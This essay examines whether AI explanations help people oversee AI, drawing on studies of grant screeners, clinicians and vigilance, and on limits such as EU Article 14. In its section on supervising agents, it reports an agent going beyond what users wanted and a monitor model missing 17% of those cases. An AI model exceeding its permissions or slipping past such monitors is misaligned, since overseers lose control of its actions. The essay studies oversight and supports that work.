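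For the loan officer's hundred answers, the persuasive explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 percentage points (from 60 to 66 out of 70) and of wrong answers by 20 points (from 20 to 26 out of 30), so $D$ is about −11. The informative explanation also raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 points but lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 20, so $D$ is about 29. If people find explanations equally convincing for right and wrong answers, $D$ is close to zero, however much they trust the system.

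Experimenters can include the comparison by giving some participants explanations that argue for false answers in the same style and at the same length. This also prevents a system that is nearly always right from getting credit for merely persuading people of answers that happen to be correct.

$D$ doesn't show whether the explanation is true of the AI. Sun warns that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence. To test faithfulness, researchers can change the factor an explanation cites and see whether the output changes. For example, if an explanation gives an applicant's income as the main reason for a refusal, substantially raising the income should usually change the score.

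A prediction test can then show whether the listener has learned anything about the AI, if the test concentrates on cases where the AI does something the listener wouldn't expect. Most of Yang and colleagues' photographs were such cases. Someone who has only heard their own opinions repeated will predict those cases no better than before, although they may be more confident in their predictions.

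## Evidence from work: professional decisions and continuous supervision

Professionals know their subject, so they should believe a plausible but wrong explanation less often than laboratory volunteers do. But they have other cases waiting, and some have to supervise an AI system all day.

### Screening health proposals

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social enterprises, received 531 proposals for its 2024 challenge on fair access to health care. Its staff usually reject about half of submissions in a first screening round. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues built a field experiment around this round, using 48 randomly chosen proposals. Of the 228 screeners, 72 were experts from MIT Solve's staff and reviewers, and 156 were students or recent graduates, including 113 undergraduates on a business course.

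GPT-4 recommended passing or rejecting each proposal on five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the applicants had built a prototype, and two called for judgment, such as whether the proposal was good enough to send to an outside reviewer. Each screener judged proposals under two of three conditions: without AI, with the recommendations alone, and with the recommendations and a written rationale for each.

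The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's:

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a matter of fact | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Adding the rationale made a clear difference only to rejections based on judgment. A screener can check whether an application includes a prototype, but can't look up whether a proposal is good enough. The effect was about the same for experts and students.

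More agreement with GPT-4 is an improvement only if GPT-4 was right. The newest version of the study counts a decision as correct if it matches the verdict of a separate expert panel. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that bare recommendations improved screeners' decisions by this standard, but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales led screeners to wrongly reject substantially more proposals that the panel would have passed. They also led to fewer wrong acceptances, according to a summary by the consultancy Okoone, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, which says the panel had four members. Screeners still agreed with GPT-4 54% of the time without AI and about 75% of the time with either kind of help.

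The panel's verdict is an opinion, since nobody can yet know which projects would have improved anyone's health. The findings on quality also changed between versions of the paper. The earliest, which used outside judges' ratings, found that screeners given only recommendations chose better proposals than either of the other groups. The 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reported that both kinds of AI help led to better choices than no help. In all three versions, rationales made people follow GPT-4 more but did not improve their choices any more than recommendations alone did.

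The errors suggest that the rationales mainly made screeners stricter. GPT-4 recommended passing only 20 of the 48 proposals (42%), because the researchers had set its threshold to suit MIT Solve's aim of rejecting more than half. Screeners passed 68% without AI, 62% with recommendations alone and 57% with rationales. Anyone who rejects more proposals overall will make more wrong rejections and fewer wrong acceptances, even if they are no worse at telling good proposals from bad ones. How much harm this does depends on the next stage, where a reviewer can still turn down a weak proposal that got through but nobody looks again at a rejected one.

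### Clinicians

Although a diagnosis usually has a firmer right answer than a funding decision, much of the research on doctors has asked only whether explanations raise their trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found ten that tested this with practising clinicians. Explanations raised trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how complex and coherent they were. This evidence is thin, because all ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias and one surveyed only ten physicians.

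Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, they gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. Clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. A good AI model improved their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if they also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

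The researchers had also built models with deliberate biases. One favoured a diagnosis of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fok and Weld had described a diagnosis based on something outside the lung as the rare kind of flaw that a feature attribution can expose. The heat maps showed this flaw but gave clinicians little protection from it. Most of the clinicians hadn't known that AI models could have systematic biases of this kind, so they may not have been looking for one.

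Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared doctors with the public. They asked 623 laypeople to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, with help from an AI that was right about ten of them. The table shows how much the AI changed people's accuracy, in percentage points:

| Shown with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
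|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations had the best overall result because the AI was right five times in six, but they did the most damage when it was wrong. If people kept following the AI at the same rates, the written explanations would do worse than the answer alone once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

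The 153 primary care physicians in the study had a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 cases. On their own, they put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which covers the version published in *Nature Medicine*. The difference between these gains was not statistically significant. The explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy.

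Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians resisted the AI's errors and benefited whether or not it was right. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without its help, so there were few correct diagnoses for its errors to change. They also ignored a lot of good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but physicians who had its help put the right diagnosis first in only 33%. Their apparent resistance to its errors may partly be a reluctance to follow the AI at all.

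Physicians and laypeople also did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its answer before forming their own view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred especially strongly when they read a written explanation first. Expertise seems to help most when experts form their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer.

### What people read in two and a half minutes

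MIT Solve's screeners had a timer that counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal. GPT-4's rationales were about 200 words each, which takes around 50 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Reading the rationales for all five criteria would take more than four minutes. Screeners spent about the same time on a proposal with or without rationales, so any time they spent reading them left less time for the application itself.

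This may be why the rationales were so influential. Wright quotes the researchers' conclusion that the text replaced independent verification. Their evidence includes a record of mouse clicks. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual grounds, screeners with rationales were more likely to overrule it if they clicked around more. But clicking was not randomly assigned, and screeners who already disagreed had a reason to look for evidence. In an interview for the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver’s Seat?*, Boussioux said that experts tended to look for proof of the AI's suggestions and usually ended up agreeing, and that the AI did not make screening faster.

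Eye tracking shows more directly what busy professionals read. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked where 19 intensive-care doctors looked while making prescribing decisions in a hospital's simulation suite. The doctors looked longer at the AI's unsafe recommendations than at its safe ones, but they didn't look any longer at the explanations beside them. There was no clear relation between how useful they said an explanation was and how much they looked at it. The sample is small, but the results suggest that doctors who suspect an error may turn to the patient's data rather than to the AI's explanation.

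### Long watches and reliable machines

Screeners and doctors at least make a decision on every case, while a supervisor may have to watch a system that is nearly always right and step in when it is wrong.

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a plain clock face whose pointer jumped once a second. Twelve times in each half-hour it made a double jump, and the person watching had to press a key. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that people missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter or more after that. Performance held up if people rested every other half-hour or were told immediately whether they were right. Psychologists still disagree about whether long watches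 exhaust people's attention or bore them until their minds wander.

Reading an AI's answers is less monotonous than watching a clock, but the errors may be rarer than Mackworth's double jumps. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to checking luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people got used to finding nothing and stopped looking sooner.

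Automation also creates a problem called complacency, which is checking a machine too little because it usually works. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. They noticed about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between higher and lower. They also did well when watching for faults was their only task, so their poor detection came from having other tasks to do.

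*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. But someone who depends on a good system has reason to check it less, and some philosophers think trust consists in doing so. Checking less is a mistake only when the system's error rate and the consequences of an error justify more checking.

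A more accurate AI can lead its users to make worse decisions. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* revisits *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment by Dell'Acqua with professional recruiters who assessed job applications. Recruiters with a highly accurate AI made less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with a less accurate AI.

Paying people to check AI may be expensive. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes Bastani and Cachon's argument that human overseers become harder and more expensive to motivate as AI becomes more reliable. The cost-benefit account from the maze experiments offers one reason. If an AI is right 90% of the time, checking is worthwhile only if the reward for catching an error is more than ten times the cost of a check. At 99.9%, the reward must be more than a thousand times the cost.

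### One supervisor's hour

Even a supervisor who never gets bored has only so many minutes. Let $r$ be the number of outputs per hour, $m$ the minutes needed to check one, and $T$ the minutes in each hour that the supervisor has for checking. The share of outputs the supervisor can check is

$$k = \min\!\left(1, \frac{T}{r\,m}\right)$$

Suppose a loan officer supervises a system that decides 60 applications an hour. A proper check takes three minutes, and the officer's other duties leave 45 minutes of each hour for checking. Checking every decision would take 180 minutes, so the officer can check only a quarter of them.

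The officer won't notice every error in that quarter, either. If they notice a share $d$ of the errors when they look, they catch a share $k\,d$ of all errors. With $d = 0.7$, they catch 17.5%.

An explanation can change both the share of decisions the officer checks and $d$, the share of errors the officer notices among them. If it takes an extra minute to read, the officer can check only 18.75% of the decisions and would need to notice 93% of the errors among them to catch as many as before. If it halves the time per check, the officer can check twice as many decisions, or half of the total. But if it is also persuasive enough to cut $d$ from 0.7 to 0.35, the officer catches 17.5% of all errors, the same as before.

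MIT Solve had more than 2,200 applicants across its 2024 challenges, and two people normally screen each one independently. At two and a half minutes per screening, this takes over 180 hours, not including time spent discussing disagreements.

### How people supervise AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user's permission by default before steps such as changing a file or running certain commands. In principle, this gives the user control over each risky step.

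Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93% of permission requests. Like the agreement fraction in laboratory studies, this figure does not show whether users agreed so often because the actions were fine or because they had stopped reading.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, another Anthropic study from early 2026, shows how supervision changes with experience. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the next.)

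Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, and watching may be a better use of a skilled programmer's time, but the data can't show whether it is safer. Experienced users may give the agent different tasks, and a count of interruptions doesn't show whether people interrupted when it mattered.

Watching for trouble is also the kind of work that Mackworth's participants did badly, and the periods to be watched are getting longer. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will read along for 45 minutes, and someone running several agents at once can't read along with all of them.

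### Article 14 and Green's criticism

The European Union's AI Act relies on people to supervise "high-risk" AI systems, which include most systems that score people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

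The EU planned to apply these rules from August 2026. An amendment has since postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Article 14 addresses the right problem, but awareness is a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The article also sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases per person. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support, and a regulator could read "support" to include time. Otherwise, the loan officer could have the power to override every decision but time to look at only a quarter of them.

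Green (2022) criticised rules of this kind more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. After examining 41 policies, Green argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm because a human in the loop makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and gives its makers and buyers someone else to blame. Green proposed putting the burden on institutions instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and give the public a chance to review its case.

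The fact that clinicians followed a visibly biased model supports Green's view of what people can do, but some people do catch errors, and explanations can help them. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) includes an experiment in which people without relevant expertise judged product quality with an AI's help. Those who saw only the AI's scores overruled 65.8% of its wrong predictions, while those who also saw explanations overruled 79.1%. The group with explanations also followed slightly more of the AI's accurate scores (95.2% compared with 92.9%). The explanations highlighted parts of a product's image, so people could check those parts for defects, but few lending decisions can be checked so directly.

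This makes Green's demand for evidence more convincing than the general claim that oversight fails. Whether a person can supervise a system depends on the task, the workload and how visible the errors are. An organisation can test all of these before it relies on the person. Besides Article 14, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems also cover accuracy, testing and risk management, so the law doesn't leave everything to the overseer.

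### Sampling, alerts and selective review

If nobody can check everything, the supervisor needs some way of choosing what to check.

Random sampling is the simplest. It gives an honest estimate of how often the system is wrong, but it catches few individual errors. Someone who checks 5% of outputs will find at most about 5% of the mistakes. Rare errors also need large samples. If a share $e$ of outputs is wrong, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains at least one error is

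$$1 - (1-e)^n$$

A supervisor must check 299 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding an error if one in a hundred is wrong, and nearly 3,000 if one in a thousand is.

An organisation can also mix known errors into the sample. Airports do this by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, which shows how many threats screeners miss and makes threats less rare. There is some evidence that this could help keep people alert. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people were less likely to miss rare targets after short bursts of frequent ones with feedback.

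Alerts direct attention to particular cases, but they work badly when most of them are false. Hospital systems that warn doctors about drug interactions are the standard example. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, reviewed studies in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings. Many of the overrides were justified because the warning didn't matter for that patient, but a doctor who has dismissed many useless warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it.

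Newer alerts can be much more selective. The auto mode in Claude Code uses a second AI model to review the agent's actions and block dangerous ones. Anthropic reported that this second model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. If one action in a thousand were harmful and a person reviewed everything the second model blocked, that person would see about 48 out of 10,000 actions. About eight of those would be harmful, and about two other harmful actions would get through.

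A person can manage to read 48 actions, and since one alert in six is real, each is worth reading. Whether they would catch more this way depends on how well they would have read all 10,000, and the 93% approval rate gives no reason to expect that they would have read them well. The estimate of missed cases comes from a very small sample, so the true share could be about double or half the estimate.

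Selective review lets the AI decide clear cases and sends only doubtful ones to people. Some of the best evidence for it comes from experiments in which AI advice had disappointing results. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) is an interview with Moehring, an economist who gave AI help to fact-checkers and radiologists. In the fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people gave the AI's predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was selective review. Nearly all the benefit came from automating the cases where the AI was confident, and showing people its predictions on the others added almost nothing.

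If the system decided three-quarters of the loan officer's 60 applications by itself, the remaining 15 would take exactly the 45 minutes available. But the officer would never see an error the system made with confidence. The adaptive explanations of beer reviews also failed on this kind of error.

MIT Solve now screens applications with a tool, described in its *Did AI Get It Right?*, that labels each one "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff decide only the "To Review" applications, and they rejected between 59% and 73% of these, depending on the challenge. Staff also audited 80 applications the tool had decided alone, and agreed with it on 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that staff would have rejected, an error that a later reviewer can correct.

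The other two were rejections that people would have passed. On a second look, staff agreed with the tool on one and thought the other would not have reached the semi-finals anyway. This is reassuring, but 80 cases are too few to rule out an overall disagreement rate as high as 20%. MIT Solve doesn't report how many of the 80 were rejections, so its audit can't give a rate for wrongful rejections, which no later stage would catch. A sample drawn only from rejected applications would measure that rate with far less work.

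The audit also found that staff thought at least one of the tool's listed reasons was incorrect for 53% of the applications that both they and the tool had rejected. Staff judged 63% of the tool's written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. MIT Solve has decided not to send them yet.

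## Philosophical arguments: whether justified trust needs explanation

MIT Solve relies on its screening tool because staff usually agree with its decisions, even though they often find fault with its reasons. Whether a good record can justify trust without an explanation depends partly on what trust is. Philosophers disagree about that, and experiments alone can't settle it.

### Trust as not checking

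Several philosophers hold that trusting someone means not supervising them. A parent who trusts a babysitter, for example, doesn't phone every half-hour. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, apply this idea to doctors who use AI. On their account, trusting a system means relying on it with little or no monitoring, where monitoring means checking whether the system has done its job properly.

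Their examples show that a doctor can check too little or a lot for different reasons:

| | Checks little | Checks a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Good grounds for thinking the AI trustworthy | Has used it many times, knows its typical errors and has discussed its design with the engineers | Thinks it useful, but only if a skilled doctor watches for obvious errors |
| No good grounds | Likes the interface or has heard colleagues praise it | Started the job a few days ago and has never used it |

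Only the first doctor in the table has the kind of trust that Ferrario and Loi think explanations should produce. This doctor has good reason to believe the AI is trustworthy, and checks it less because of that belief. A doctor who has read excellent test results but has no opportunity to check the AI doesn't have this kind of trust, and neither does a loan officer who leaves three-quarters of decisions unchecked for lack of time.

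Ferrario and Loi conclude that an explanation fosters trust if and only if it justifies the belief that the AI is trustworthy and, through that belief, leads the person to monitor it less. They doubt that explanations given to users can do this. A doctor who reads an explanation to decide whether to accept an output is still monitoring the AI. If the doctor stops reading, the explanation can't help them catch an error.

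*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* (2023) argues that explanations can't serve their purpose once someone trusts the system, because using an explanation well requires a questioning attitude, and trusting a system means putting questions about its reliability out of mind.

The conflict is less severe if people check at some times and not at others. A doctor could read every explanation for the first month and only a sample after that. Ferrario and Loi consider a similar objection and reply that the AI's measured accuracy, which testers can establish without explanations, justifies the later trust.

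That reply overlooks flaws that accuracy tests can miss, such as the wolf-and-husky classifier's reliance on snow. If explanations can expose a flaw like this, then a careful search that finds nothing is also evidence about the system. Suppose that 20% of systems with good test scores depend on some such shortcut, and that inspecting the explanations exposes it with probability $q$ and never raises a false alarm. After an inspection that finds nothing, the chance that the system has a shortcut is

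$$\frac{0.2\,(1-q)}{0.2\,(1-q) + 0.8}$$

With $q = 0.6$, the chance falls from 20% to about 9%, which could justify checking less. With $q = 0.1$, it falls only to about 18%. The clinicians who saw heat maps of biased pneumonia models were probably closer to the second case, since the maps did little to protect them from the bias.

### Trusting a doctor who doesn't fully trust the AI

Ferrario and Loi are more hopeful about patients. A patient usually has to trust an AI and a doctor working together, and explanations might make this pair more reliable.

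Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about a photograph of a skin lesion. The AI is more accurate on average than doctors with the same experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. A heat map then shows that the AI relied on patches of the image far from the lesion, and the dermatologist goes with their own judgment. The patient can trust the doctor and the AI together without monitoring them, because the doctor is monitoring the AI. Ferrario and Loi acknowledge the apparent paradox that the public can trust AI only if the public can trust users not to trust AI completely.

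This removes the conflict by having one person trust and another check, as *Attitudinal Tensions* also suggests, but it works only if the doctor catches errors. Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations can be a sign that a doctor and an AI are reliable together, because data on how accurate a particular doctor is with an AI is hard to collect and unlikely to reach patients. Explanations are a poor sign of this, since the meta-analyses found that adding them had almost no average effect on accuracy. A patient can therefore infer very little about whether a diagnosis is right from knowing that their doctor sees heat maps. Ferrario and Loi do say that researchers should test the idea by measuring how accurate such pairs are.

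### Why a record might be enough

Other philosophers think trust does not need explanations. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, quotes London's 2019 argument that hospitals should judge AI, like medicines, by how well it works in tests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although nobody is sure why it works. Some treatments that doctors chose on theoretical grounds, however, turned out to harm patients. If hospitals choose a less accurate AI system because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed or have tests they don't need.

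Durán and Formanek developed a general theory of this kind in 2018, originally for computer simulations. Under their "computational reliabilism", people are justified in believing a system's results if they come from a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, list evidence that can show a process is reliable, including the system's technical robustness, its fit with established scientific uses of computers, and the way scientific communities come to accept results.

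A record in this sense includes more than an accuracy score. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with 95% accuracy. They argue that a court still could not trust it, because sentencing someone for the shape of their nose would violate their rights. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, adds that computational reliabilism would not count the network as reliable, since expert knowledge suggests that faces don't indicate criminality. But to apply this test, someone has to know what the system bases its answers on, which is obvious when the only input is a face but was not obvious for the husky classifier that was detecting snow.

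Durán and Pozzi also argue that explanations can't provide the justification people want from them. A program that explains another program might itself be biased or wrong. Checking it requires another explanatory program, which needs checking too. People must either accept one of the programs on faith or continue until they reach one they can inspect themselves, which may take too many steps to be useful.

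In the 2023 paper, Buijsman replies that the problem affects only some kinds of explanation. A simplified copy of a model may misrepresent it, but a counterfactual explanation correctly identifies a change that would alter the output. A loan officer can confirm this by entering a higher income for the applicant and running the model again. Defenders of reliabilism also have weak grounds for the objection, because they could test an explanation program for reliability as they would any other system.

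Buijsman objects to London's comparison with medicines because a medicine is not a decision. A doctor who can't say how lithium works can still say why they prescribed it for this patient. This objection is only partly convincing, because a doctor who uses an opaque AI can also give a reason, which is that the system did well in trials. But that reason is the same for every patient and doesn't tell any of them why the AI classified their scan as cancer. Another weakness of the comparison is that an aspirin tablet will have the same contents next year, whereas developers update AI systems and hospitals use them on new kinds of patients.

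### Which kinds of trust need an explanation

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that the answer depends on what kind of trust is at issue. In an interview for ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), Baron illustrates several:

- **Reliance** is being willing to use something without thinking about it too hard, as people do with a ladder.
- **Moderate trust** goes further. A person may stop questioning whether to use the system, or give it authority to decide for them, much as they might give a lawyer power of attorney.
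- **Strong trust** includes an expectation of goodwill or moral commitment, such as someone might have of a friend who looks after their cat.

Strong trust requires an explanation of some kind, because nobody can reasonably believe that a friend is acting out of goodwill without some idea of the friend's motives. But Baron thinks that strong trust in today's AI is a mistake, since these systems don't have the kind of mind that goodwill requires. Reliance and moderate trust are appropriate for AI, and a good record is enough to justify them. Someone who found an alien device that kept recommending excellent recipes could reasonably come to rely on it, even if it were impossible in principle to explain. Baron accepts that explanations make it easier to rely on a system, but denies that they are necessary.

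Fan has objected that opaque systems are not appropriate objects of trust at all. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, reviews the dispute between Baron and Fan and finds that, given good evidence from past performance, Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

That evidence is easier to get in the recipe example than in lending. The device's owner learns within hours whether a recipe was good, and a bad one ruins only a dinner. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and by then it may have replaced the model.

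People also have to take notice of the record. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman (2026) describes, a model's stated accuracy had little effect on how often people agreed with it. People told the model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those told it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time. Seeing how the model performed had more effect, but people still agreed about 75% of the time with a model they had seen get only 55% of cases right.

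### When conditions change

Even a long and excellent record covers only the kinds of cases in it. Suppose a risk model is wrong about 5% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed ones, and the bank has so far lent only to salaried people. If the self-employed come to make up a share $s$ of applicants, the overall error rate will be

$$0.05\,(1-s) + 0.30\,s$$

At $s = 0.2$ the error rate has doubled to 10%. The bank's record gave no warning, because it contained no self-employed borrowers.

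Buijsman cites an experiment by Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with help from a chatbot. People who saw only its answers relied on it more than people who also saw explanations. When its accuracy later fell, people went on relying on it as much as before, and those who had relied on it most while it was accurate did worst overall. Buijsman takes this as evidence that explanations reduce the risk of over-reliance. The explanations may have done so just by making people rely on the chatbot less from the start, which would also have led them to miss some correct answers while it was accurate.

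People can't rely on explanations to detect a change in conditions either, because explanations can stop matching the model without looking any different. Testing the model again on the new applicants would be a better safeguard, though this also requires waiting until borrowers repay or default.

Some failures are hard to foresee even with extensive testing. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. Buijsman uses this case to show that people seldom understand opaque systems well enough to predict their mistakes. After the mistake, however, the likely cause was easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour, without an explanation from the system.

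### Oversight and the right to object

Buijsman's main argument in the 2026 paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. Even then, an accurate AI isn't enough, because in high-stakes settings it usually advises a person who makes the decision. In one experiment, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time without AI and 53.9% of the time with an AI that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases.

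This shows that people can fail to use good advice, but not that explanations would prevent it. Buijsman concedes that feature attributions and counterfactuals have barely improved people's decisions, which he thinks is because these methods don't give people real understanding. The highlighted maze paths support the idea that a better explanation can help, but nobody yet knows how to produce one for most high-stakes decisions. Buijsman also accepts that there is no outcome-based argument against using an opaque system if it still leads to better results overall.

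The argument is stronger for mistakes that people discover after a decision. A refused applicant who can see the data the bank used can point out that the bank recorded the wrong income. But if the data is right and the reasoning is bad, the applicant needs to know the reasoning to challenge it. Developers also need to know why a system went wrong to prevent the same mistake, although retraining may be the only repair available.

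Other philosophers think people are owed reasons even if giving them would not improve outcomes. Vredenburgh argues for a right to "informed self-advocacy", which includes knowing the rules well enough to pursue one's goals and challenge unfair treatment. Vaassen argues that without explanations people lose some of their ability to shape their own lives. Lazar holds that those who use AI to exercise power over others must be able to explain their decisions for that power to be legitimate in a democracy.

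These are good reasons to give explanations, but they don't show that trust depends on explanations. An applicant who learns that the bank refused them because of someone else's debts will probably trust the bank less. The explanation is still useful, because the applicant can now get the decision corrected.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people are owed a justification rather than an explanation. An explanation gives the reasons that actually led to a decision, while a justification gives good reasons for it. When an appeals court reviews a ruling, it asks whether the judge's stated reasons are sound, not what privately moved the judge. A patient who is low on the waiting list for a kidney needs to know whether the order is fair. Relevant considerations might include each patient's need and chance of a successful transplant, and a commitment to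 ignore race. A LIME chart of the patient's own result doesn't show whether the order is fair. Understanding a system also doesn't always make it trustworthy. If a perfectly transparent algorithm for allocating organs penalised people who drove red sports cars, anyone who understood it would trust it less.

A justification is enough for judging whether a policy is fair, but not always for planning what to do next. Suppose a bank justifies a refusal by citing the applicant's debts, when the model had penalised them for their postcode. The applicant could spend two years paying off the debts and be refused again. They need a true statement of what would change the result, such as a counterfactual explanation.

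Buijsman proposes that an opaque AI system's output should not be too close to the final decision, so that people can still explain the decisions that matter. For example, one medical system suggests possible diagnoses and further tests for patients who may have sepsis, but doesn't predict whether they have it. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI examined each scan separately, and a warning from either led to more tests. A health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score highly enough and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI help.

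A bank could copy the insurer. The system would approve the clearest applications, and the loan officer would decide the others without seeing a score, so every refused applicant could get the officer's own reasons. This is practical, but it has two weaknesses. The officer knows that the system didn't approve the applicant, which may influence the decision. Also, if the system rarely approves self-employed people, they will face more delay and closer scrutiny than others, and the officer's reasons for a refusal won't explain that.

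### Declining to rely

Truong and colleagues suggest that trust may have to take the place of an explanation that fails, but people can also decline to rely on the system. Whether a loan officer should rely on it depends on its record and the stakes.

Suppose a loan earns the bank €1,000 if the borrower repays and costs it €10,000 otherwise. The system predicts that an applicant will repay, and its record shows that such predictions are right with probability $p$. If the officer has nothing else to go on, lending is better than refusing when

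$$1{,}000\,p > 10{,}000\,(1-p)$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 91%. At 85%, the bank would lose an average of €650 per loan, so the officer should not follow the prediction. At 95%, it would gain an average of €450, and the officer could reasonably follow the prediction without an explanation. If there is no record at all, the failure of an explanation gives the officer no reason to start trusting the system.

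Declining to use a system can also cause harm, as London argues about missed diagnoses. In an emergency with no doctor available, even a poorly tested system may be the best option.

Some people can't choose whether to depend on AI. A loan applicant, for example, usually has no say in whether the bank uses it, and its output affects them whether or not they trust it. Dependence on AI may therefore become hard to avoid, but it doesn't show that people trust AI, because trust is a willingness to depend and people can depend on a system unwillingly.

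### Explanations for auditors and developers

Auditors and developers, like the researchers in the apartment-price experiments, usually have more time, technical knowledge and reason to look for faults than users do. In the calculation about hidden shortcuts, a skilled auditor would have a higher $q$ than a busy doctor.

Users would then accept the auditor's findings on testimony, as they already accept regulators' findings about medicines. Babic and colleagues point out that people trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. People wouldn't trust a drug regulator's approval if they thought the regulator had no interest in patients' safety. In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach (2021) similarly recommends making the social and technical setting around an AI trustworthy,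 not only the system itself.

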